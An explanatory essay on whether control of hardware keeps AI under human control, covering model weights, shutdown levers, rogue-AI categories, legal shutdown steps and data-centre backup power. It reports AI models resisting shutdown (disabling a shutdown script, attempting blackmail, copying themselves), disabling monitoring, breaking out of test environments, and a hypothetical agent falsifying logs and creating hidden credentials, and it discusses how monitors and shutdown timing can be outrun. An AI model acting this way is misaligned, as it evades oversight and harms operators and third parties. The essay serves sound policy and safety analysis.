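# Does control of the hardware keep AI systems under human control?

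## What does an AI system need in order to run, and what counts as controlling it?

The hardware argument is that humans keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) because every AI runs on machines that people own and can switch off. The premise is true. A chatbot used on a phone usually runs on computers in a data center, and those computers have an owner, an electricity supply and a network connection. Whether this gives people control is harder to say, partly because people who discuss it are often vague about which parts an AI needs in order to run and what "control" would consist of.

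### Weights, chips and memory

The leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight or parameter. In training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce those mistakes. The result is a file of numbers, usually called "the weights", and for most purposes that file is the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power ("compute") can run it.

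The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on advanced AI, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. An accelerator is a chip for the kind of arithmetic AI models need, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU).

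Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. It needs far less compute than training, so a company with enough chips to train a model has enough to run many copies of it at once. But Bengio and colleagues report that "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard mathematics and science problems when they have more compute for those steps. A chip supplier can therefore make such a model less capable, without stopping it, by supplying fewer chips.

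Memory usually determines where a model can run. The accelerators have to reread all or a large share of the weights for every word fragment the model produces, so the weights need to be in the accelerators' own fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. The memory needed to hold the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 GB). A common type of data centre accelerator has 80 GB of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them just to hold the model (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, far too much for a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to fit into four bits, or half a byte, loses some accuracy but shrinks the model to about 13.5 GB, which fits on that one card.

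Both figures are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. It needs software, electricity and cooling. It also needs a network connection for anyone outside the room to use it, or for it to affect anything there.

A terabyte of weights also fits on a portable drive. The weights don't run there or draw power, so there is nothing to switch off. Cutting the electricity to the 13 accelerators stops the running copy, but the stored copy can still be loaded onto any other 13.

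### Closed models, open models and agents

Who has the stored copies depends on how the developer released the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns, rents or otherwise trusts, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

The security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the difference in 2026 while investigating a break-in at its servers. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team first tried to analyse the attack logs with two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2,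 an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware. Z.ai had no control over how the team used it, which helped Hugging Face but would have helped an attacker just as much.

Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models, whose weights are kept secret. In distillation, engineers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is a separate file, so deleting every copy of the teacher would not delete the student.

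A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. The model picks a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, then reads the result and picks the next action. The parts of a system can run in different places. For example, a programmer may run an agent such as Claude Code in a terminal, a window for typing commands, so that the commands take effect on the programmer's laptop while the model runs in a distant data centre. Shutting the laptop ends that piece of work, but the model keeps serving other users.

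### Who holds a lever over a running model

Several parties usually have some control over a commercial AI service, each through different means. The phrase "people own the machines" obscures this by suggesting a single owner with a single way to shut them off.

| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights of a closed model, and the service that customers connect to | Withdraw the model, retrain it, or cut off a customer |
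| Customer | An account, and the passwords and permissions that it gave to an agent | End its own sessions and revoke the agent's access |
| Cloud provider | The servers that it rents out | Shut down the rented machines or suspend the account |
| Data centre operator | The building, its wiring and its cooling | Cut the power to a rack, a hall or the whole site |
| Network carrier | The cables in and out | Disconnect the site, although the machines inside keep running |
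| Power utility | The grid supply | Cut the supply, although batteries and generators may keep the site going for a time |
| State | Legal authority over whatever is in its territory | Order any of the others to act, or seize the machines |

Sometimes one company has several of these forms of control. Google develops models, designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centres. Bengio and colleagues point out that other developers train their models on compute from specialised providers, and a company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's AI.

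The people best placed to notice that something is wrong with an AI are often not the people who can cut its power. Suppose an insurer offers its customers an assistant of this kind. The insurer pays a developer for access to a closed model. The developer rents servers from a cloud provider, which leases a hall in someone else's building, in a country where the insurer might do no business. The insurer's staff can read every conversation but probably don't know which building the model runs in. The electric utility's engineers can cut power to the building but don't know which models run there. The cloud provider knows which customer is renting which machines but may know little about what the software on them is doing.

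The controls towards the bottom of the table are also less selective. A customer can end one session, while a utility that cuts off a data centre stops everything in it, including any services that hospitals and banks run there.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, most of this no longer applies. The developer has no means of controlling it, there may be no cloud provider, and one person with a graphics card at home can be the customer, the machine's owner and its operator.

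### What counts as control

Policymakers have no shared, usable account of what "loss of control" means, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), even though the phrase appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and the safety policies of several AI companies. Müller and Snell (2026) similarly complain that even researchers who discuss loss of control at length tend not to establish first what control is.

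*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines it as a model departing from its authorised constraints so far that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

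The RAND and IST definitions of loss of control can classify the same case differently, including the cases that matter most for the hardware argument. Suppose an agent spends a weekend sabotaging a company's safety systems unnoticed, while the off switch works the whole time. RAND's definition depends on whether oversight in fact constrains the AI. Oversight failed here, so this was a loss of control if the consequences were grave enough. It is doubtful that it was one under IST's definition, which depends on what people are able to do, since the operator could have stopped the agent at any moment had anyone noticed. RAND's definition seems better for testing the hardware argument because it does not assume that having a switch is enough.

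Müller and Snell tie control to the "setting and getting of goals". A person who can switch a system off can set and achieve one goal, which is to stop the system. Other goals are more demanding, so it helps to distinguish three grades of control.

**Stopping this copy** means shutting down one running copy of a model on particular machines. It requires knowing which machines those are and being able to reach them, or to give orders to someone who can. Owning the hardware affects this grade of control more directly than any other.

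**Stopping every copy** requires finding every machine running the model and all the stored weights that someone, or the AI itself, could use to restart it. For a closed model that has never left the developer's servers, a complete list may exist. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model, and Somani and colleagues warn that people can use and modify these models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a participant in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C. says the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers internationally, but still lost. Locking everything down had taken them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The exercise shows how well-informed people could carry out a planned shutdown and still miss a copy, although the outcome of a game is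 not evidence of what a real AI could do.

**Directing what the system does** means getting it to pursue the goals that people set and to leave other things alone. Someone who can stop a system but not direct it can only let it carry on as it is or shut it down. Being able to shut it down may be enough to prevent a disaster, if someone recognises the disaster in time and can do without the service. But when a company says that its AI is under control, it means more than being able to shut it down.

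The grades of control do not follow a strict order. Anyone who can stop every copy of a model can stop any particular one, but a hobbyist may be able to direct an open-weight model on a home computer very well and still have no power over the thousands of other copies.

### Four types of rogue activity

News reports in 2026 used "escape", "breakout" and "rogue AI" for different kinds of events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguished four types, using that year's attack on Hugging Face as a running example. Breaking in and breaking out had already happened by October 2026, when the essay appeared. Sourbut described the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as hypothetical but perhaps close to happening.

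*Breaking in* is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, through technical means or trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year. An AI may break into another system while still running on its owner's machines.

*Breaking out* means getting past the limits that an AI's operators have put around it. Often the limit is a sandbox, a virtual computer that engineers set up inside a real one. An agent in a sandbox can access only the files there, and the engineers can restrict its use of the internet. *AI escaped its sandbox: what does that actually mean?*, an explainer for non-programmers, describes an escape as a sequence of commands that gives the agent more access than the designers intended. The weights need not move. The operators have failed to direct the system, but they can still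 turn off the machine it runs on.

In a *full escape*, which is what many people picture when they hear the word "escape", the AI gets a copy of itself running on computers that its owner does not control. A person or an AI has to copy the weights out of the owner's systems, which is called exfiltration, and then install a working copy on another machine with enough memory. If the AI installs the copy without human help, that is self-replication. The result is a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. The owner can still stop the original copy, but that does not stop the escaped one.

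In *insider infiltration*, an AI causes harm without escaping its owner's hardware. The idea comes from personnel security, where the threat is an employee with authorized access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies it to "a trusted AI insider causing harm to achieve its goals". Because the AI runs with its owner's approval, nobody has a reason to use the levers in the table, even though they all still work.

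The word "rogue" is disputed. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, argues in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* that it does not fit the models that left their test environment and got into Hugging Face. Sourbut uses the word freely but sets aside the question of why AI systems do such things. The four types apply whether or not "rogue" is the right word, because they classify events by which boundary the AI crossed. A model that blunders across a boundary while pursuing a test score still counts.

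## Why might owning the hardware keep an AI under control?

"You can always unplug it" sounds like a single claim, but it takes several to get from the existence of an off switch to the safety of the people near it. Spelled out, the hardware argument goes like this:

1. Every running copy of an AI is on a physical machine.
2. Every such machine has an owner and a location.
3. The owner can cut the machine's power or its network connection.
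4. The owner will know when to do so.
5. The owner will be willing to, and allowed to.
6. The owner will do it in time.
7. No other copy will survive to carry on.

Therefore, people can stop any AI that becomes dangerous.

Premises 1 to 3 are close to certain. A model cannot run without a machine, and almost every machine belongs to someone. Rented servers and backup generators can make a computer harder to turn off, but a determined owner can nearly always do it. Premise 2 establishes very little, though, because a machine can have a location without anyone knowing which AI is running on it.

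Premises 4 to 7 are predictions about what people will notice and do, and about where else the weights are. Owning a computer does not make any of them true, and all four have to hold in the same incident. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raising each to 99% brings the total to about 96%, but over 20 such incidents the chance that all four hold every time is only about 45%.

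So the conclusion is much less certain than the premises people usually cite for it. The percentages are made up, and nobody has good ones. A defender could answer that most incidents would be minor, so missing one would rarely be a catastrophe. That is fair, but it turns the argument into an estimate of risk, when people usually offer it as a reason not to worry.

### What the argument has going for it

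Most proposals for making AI safe depend on things like giving the model good goals, or at least being able to tell what its goals are. Nobody knows how to do these things reliably, but cutting the power requires neither. It also works equally well whether the model is malicious, confused or following a criminal's instructions, and the person cutting the power doesn't need to know which.

An AI system also cannot run on a computer without power, however intelligent it is. Even a chess program that can beat every human alive stops calculating when its computer loses power. A clever system might hide or talk someone out of shutting it down, but it would have to do so before the power was cut.

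Finally, switching off is usually reversible. The stored weights survive a power cut, so operators can stop a system on a vague suspicion, investigate, and restart it if they were wrong. Where an outage is cheap, it makes sense to pull the plug early and often. (The survival of the weights is also what makes premise 7 so hard to guarantee.)

### Who makes the argument

The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient, but added that even if this worked, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. All seven premises were plausible at the time because the world had very few computers, each filled a room, and the operators were in the room with it.

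President Donald Trump made a looser version of this argument on 2 September 2026. Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked him whether there were guardrails in case machines learned to think for themselves and turned against humanity. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026), he replied, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear."

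Trump was talking about robots, which are the easiest case because a misbehaving robot is in plain view and has one body. But if the model that steers the robot runs in a data centre, a gear in the robot stops only the body. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* interpreted the remark as a hint at emergency shutdown technology, and objected that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

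Twelve days later, Trump made a different claim. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) reported him saying that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Under this arrangement, the state controls the companies and the companies control the machines. This supports premise 5, because a government can give orders to an unwilling owner. It gives much less support to premise 4, because officials usually know less than the company about what its models are doing. It also does nothing about a copy that no company is running.

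Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, defends a narrower version in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). Vermeer calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" ("You literally unplug a cable") and believes local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far. But Vermeer considers a global shutdown almost impossible, and says there are incentives against using a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. Vermeer accepts premises 1 to 3 and has serious doubts about 5 and 7.

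Other experts Hall interviewed doubt that "switch" is the right word. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, says a factory can have one switch for all its machines, but for AI this is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of a collection of measures to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, which are useless unless a company has decided in advance when to use them.

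The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent sceptics of AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can stay in control through ordinary safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their argument does not depend on the claim that whoever owns the hardware can switch the AI off.

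### Owned but not controlled

Many people own a computer that somebody else controls. A botnet is a network of compromised devices, such as home routers and cameras, that an attacker runs remotely without their owners' knowledge. For example, a security camera screwed to its owner's wall might send junk traffic to a bank's website every night. The owner could unplug it in seconds but has no idea that anything is wrong. An owner who found out might not bother to act, since the camera still works and the harm falls on the bank. Unplugging it would also leave the rest of the botnet running.

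So premises 1 to 3 can all be true while the owner controls nothing that matters. No AI is needed for this to happen.

A camera can't run a leading AI model. A trillion-parameter model needs 13 or more accelerators, which are expensive and draw several kilowatts, so whoever pays for them will probably notice if they are used for something else. This seems right for a small company, but a firm with 10,000 accelerators might not notice, because 13 is about 0.1% of the total and could pass for an ordinary job. The argument also doesn't cover models small enough to run on a gaming PC.

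Police and technology companies do take botnets down, as defenders can point out, but they usually do it by seizing the servers that send the commands rather than by getting every owner to unplug a device.

### A reason to avoid the switch

A capable AI might have its own reason to hide its activity from the hardware's owner, as the criminal behind a botnet does. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) recounts the researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this tendency instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the end of the game. The computer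 scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's switched off.

An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear or will to live. Suppose the agent's goal gives a value of V to finishing a task, there is a probability p that someone will switch the agent off first, and the time and effort of disabling the switch would reduce the value it gets by c. The agent can expect (1 − p)V if it leaves the switch alone and V − c if it disables it, so disabling the switch is better whenever pV is greater than c. With V = 100, p = 5% and c = 1, the agent expects 95 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it.

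One proposed fix is to make the agent indifferent to interruption. Chin traces this approach to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, and to Nate Soares and colleagues. If the agent also gets V when someone switches it off, then leaving the switch alone is worth V and disabling it is worth V − c, so the agent has no reason to disable it. But the agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, and today's language models don't contain a simple formula for V that an engineer could edit.

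The hardware argument suggests another fix, which is to make c very large. A model may be able to edit a shutdown script with one command, but it can't reach a circuit breaker in a locked room. I think this is the best reply to the self-preservation argument, but it is incomplete because an agent can also improve its prospects by reducing p. It can do this by behaving well while people are watching, which may take little effort.

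Experiments have produced several kinds of resistance, aimed at different premises:

- **The switch itself.** In 2025 Palisade Research had models solve maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to comply, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions were to allow the shutdown.
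- **The owner's willingness.** Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave 16 models access to a fictional company's emails. In one test the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, attempted blackmail.
- **The owner's knowledge, and other copies.** In tests that Apollo Research published in 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a strongly worded goal and came across evidence that conflicted with its developers' plans for it. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests. When it learned that it was about to be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2%.

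A defender can correctly point out that o3 sabotaged a script, not a power supply. The tests were also contrived, since researchers deliberately removed the harmless options, and Anthropic had not seen the blackmail in real use. Training helps too. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. However, Anthropic's researchers then found other problems, such as secret tampering with code. Good test results are also harder to trust because, in the original experiment, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it reasoned that the situation was real.

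Palisade's researchers also said that the models of the time couldn't plan well enough to carry out a meaningful self-preservation strategy. That reply was reasonable in 2025, but it is much weaker now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

An AI doesn't need a motive to be hard to switch off. Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked Sourbut, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" Sourbut's earlier essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of the answer and lists six properties that make an AI hard to unplug. The table matches these properties to the premises and adds the reply a defender might give.

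| Property | How it gets in the way | Premise at risk | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power or does damage before people can react | 6 (in time) | Automatic cut-offs are faster than people |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power, or don't realise that it will do harm | 4 (knowing when) | Monitor what it does, and its use of power and networks |
| Robustness | Backups take over when one part fails | 7 (no other copy) | The engineers who installed the backups can list them |
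| Dependence | Shutting it down would hurt people who rely on it | 5 (willing and allowed) | Keep a fallback ready |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter people from trying | 5 (willing and allowed) | Don't give it access to weapons |
| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself | 7 (no other copy) | Copies need suitable machines, which are limited in number |

The replies vary a lot in quality. Sourbut considers faster shutdown mechanisms only "a minor palliative" for rapidity and has no clear answer to robustness, which is a problem because people build robustness in on purpose. Software engineers try to eliminate any single point of failure so that customers don't lose service, and they discuss how to keep a service running if someone pulls the power supply from some of its machines. The resulting system has no single plug to pull. The defenders' reply works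 as long as the engineers' list is complete and the engineers are the ones who want to shut the system down.

There are some figures on imperceptibility. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. There were 20 attacks the monitoring never caught and only 8 it caught every time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time to act. But OpenAI overhauled its response system after that incident, and it is easier to design monitoring that catches a known attack than monitoring that catches a new one.

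Sourbut also asks who "we" are in "can we just unplug it?" People who rely on a system have some reason to resist its removal, so anyone who wants to unplug it may have to argue with them, even when the danger is fairly clear.

### Why companies might leave it plugged in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two answers to its title question. The first is that AI runs in corporate data centres, and companies don't like to shut down a source of revenue. When companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they kept the models online and explained each case away by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too artificial to count.

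Those explanations may have been correct. A model that tries and fails to steal its own weights in a made-up scenario has not stolen anything. Safety tests are meant to find worrying behavior, so it would be strange to withdraw a product used by millions of people every time one does. Executives also show some signs of taking the danger seriously. In September 2026, according to The Express Tribune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the proposal, though endorsing a slowdown costs a company much less than switching off a profitable model.

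Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer is that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it was too late for its operators to respond. By then, it could be running on stolen computers or in the data centre of a government that had agreed to shelter it.

A defender might reply that an AI only needs to hide if the switch works, and that less capable models will try to escape first and get caught, giving people plenty of warning. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this has already happened and that companies dismissed the warnings. The disagreement is partly about timing. If models go through a long period of making escape attempts that frighten their owners but get caught, the owners will have many chances to use the switch. But if models go from laughable attempts to successful ones in a few months, the owners may never see an alarming attempt that fails.

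## How would an AI in a known data centre be switched off, and who could order it?

The hardware argument is most likely to hold when people know which building the AI is in and one government has authority over everyone involved. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines that case for the United States. It concludes that if officials decided tomorrow that they had to cut the power to an AI, they could not do so quickly within the law.

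Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and whose software nobody can shut down. They exclude the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might disregard legal obstacles. They also exclude any agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, because switching off its hardware probably wouldn't stop it.

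### Six steps, from watching to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses in order, with cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company that deployed it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
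| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of the building | Officials have to reach many companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
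| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Their worked example is an agent that a mid-sized firm uses for commercial cyber operations. The firm licensed the weights of a closed model from a leading developer and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for a particular job. The agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space and power for computers. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it labels as consulting fees.

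Monitoring fails because the agent feeds the firm falsified logs. A firm could prevent this by keeping its logs where the agent can't write to them, but good monitoring is difficult even for companies that specialise in AI. Axios reports that METR, an AI research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The agent's victims have their own logs, and some will notice the break-ins, but they still have to trace the attacks back to the firm.

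Once someone has done that, the firm can try to revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in. Companies already sell tools for this. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A tool like this works well on credentials the operator has on file. In the example, however, the agent has been creating new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list. Colgan and colleagues say that real agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

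The developer of the original model can't do much either. Its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines, so the agent would keep running even if the developer cancelled the licence.

That leaves the building's operator, who has the most direct physical means of stopping the agent. Many data halls have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires, that disconnects the batteries as well as the mains. But the firm pays its rent on time, its logs look normal, and the operator has probably signed a contract promising it uninterrupted power. An operator who pushes the button because of a phone call risks a lawsuit if the caller is wrong or an impostor. A court order would remove that risk, but the operator would have to wait for it.

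The operator could also unplug only the firm's network cables, leaving the other tenants connected. The agent would keep running but could no longer reach the hospitals. If the operator refused, officials would have to find and go to every carrier serving the building, and those carriers also handle the other tenants' traffic.

Failures of the first five steps are not independent when an AI is trying to cause them. If they were independent, and each step had a 20% chance of failing, all five would fail in only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of incidents, or about 1 in 3,000. But one set of convincing false logs can defeat monitoring, leave the firm with no reason to revoke anything and make the building's operator doubt the police. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. In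 their view, an adversarial system would try to cause several failures at once.

### How quickly a willing developer can act

A developer that runs its own model on servers it controls is in a much better position than the firm in the example. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Engineers then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release.

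So a developer can switch off a lot of its own AI when it wants to. In this case it did so after the break-in, at what OpenAI calls "great cost".

OpenAI has since revised its emergency procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

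This rule is useful when staff are unsure, because the company has already decided that they should stop the model. Before stopping it, they don't have to prove that it is dangerous or debate how much money a pause would cost.

Half an hour can still be too long. Copying a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes (8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds). At 1 gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours. If an alert arrives after 30 minutes and a decision takes another 30, the developer would be in time to stop the copy on the slower connection but not on the faster one. A developer can improve its chances of stopping a copy by restricting outgoing traffic, and OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its riskier workloads from the internet. Most dangerous projects, such as the Hugging Face break-in, also take longer than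 one file transfer.

The procedure also doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, when the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released in August 2026, the company extended the monitoring to all use that involves tools. One reason not to monitor everything is that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

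OpenAI wants AI systems to be shut down without human involvement in the worst cases. In a letter to two members of Congress on 2 September, it said its engineers were building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company did not hand over the logs of the July break-in, which would have helped outsiders judge how such a system might have performed then.

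An automatic cut-off would remove the 30-minute wait, but it would be only as reliable as the detectors that trigger it. It also wouldn't help with weights that have left the developer's servers. The mid-sized firm in the Brown example would need its own detectors, a rule for when to stop the system, and someone on call at night.

### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

If neither the firm nor the building's operator will act, the electric utility could open the breaker that feeds the site. The computers would probably keep running, because data centres have backup power for when the grid supply is cut.

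A large data centre usually takes its electricity from the grid through a nearby substation. If that supply fails or its voltage strays too far from normal, an electronic switch moves the computers onto an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), typically a bank of batteries. The batteries last for some minutes, long enough for generators to start. The generators usually burn diesel, and operators commonly keep enough on site to run them for a day or more and arrange deliveries for longer outages.

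An engineer who designs these systems describes the changeover to backup power in POWER Magazine. On the American mains, the switch operates in less than a sixtieth of a second. The batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had an unplanned test of this on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) sets out the sequence of events for a committee of PJM, the regional grid operator, and includes preliminary findings from the utility Dominion Energy. At 7:56:09 am, a 230-kilovolt line tripped after a conductor pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line, but it tripped again.

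Within 24 seconds of the first trip, Dominion had lost 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand as data centres switched to their own power. The sudden loss raised the voltage on the grid, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW dropped off. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its system at the time. The figures are preliminary, and the two losses add up to more than PJM's total. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

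It was the largest event of its kind that PJM has experienced. PJM lists two earlier ones in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, of about 1,500 MW each. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, investigated the 2024 event. In NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, investigators who had talked to the data centres' owners concluded that the centres had moved their load to backup power in response to the disturbance. In the NERC slides *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate points where load had dropped, at 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 MW.

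These data centres' own protective equipment disconnected them from the grid, at dozens of sites within seconds, without anyone ordering it. By data centre operators' standards, the equipment worked well. A utility that cut the supply on purpose would trigger the same equipment.

Cutting the grid supply would stop the computers quickly only if someone also shut down the generators and disconnected the batteries, which are on the operator's property. The operator would have to cooperate or the police would have to force their way in, but officials turn to the grid because the operator won't or can't cooperate.

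The Virginia events don't show how long a data centre could keep running on backup power. Half an hour is easy, but over several days generators break down, and officials could stop the fuel trucks at the gate. A shutdown that took two days might be enough if the agent's network connections were already cut, but it would be much less useful against an agent that was still online and moving through hospital systems.

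Some data centres may not need the grid. Developers short of grid power have begun planning sites with their own power plants, including a nuclear-powered campus near Amarillo, Texas, mentioned in O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*. A utility could not cut the power to a site that makes all its own electricity.

Cutting off many data centres at once would also disturb the grid. In July 2026 PJM suddenly had far more generation than demand. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and controllers had to reduce power stations' output quickly. They restored the balance within nine minutes, and the wider public wasn't seriously disrupted. A utility could cut off one building without disturbing the grid in this way. But if officials weren't sure which building the AI was in and wanted to shut down a whole cluster, they would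 do better to warn the grid operator first.

American regulators are currently working on the opposite problem: how to keep data centres connected. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the PJM committee, after the July event. Engineers want data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances instead of disconnecting. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC paper proposes using rules from Texas as the baseline for the rest of the country. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to write the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the commission in November.

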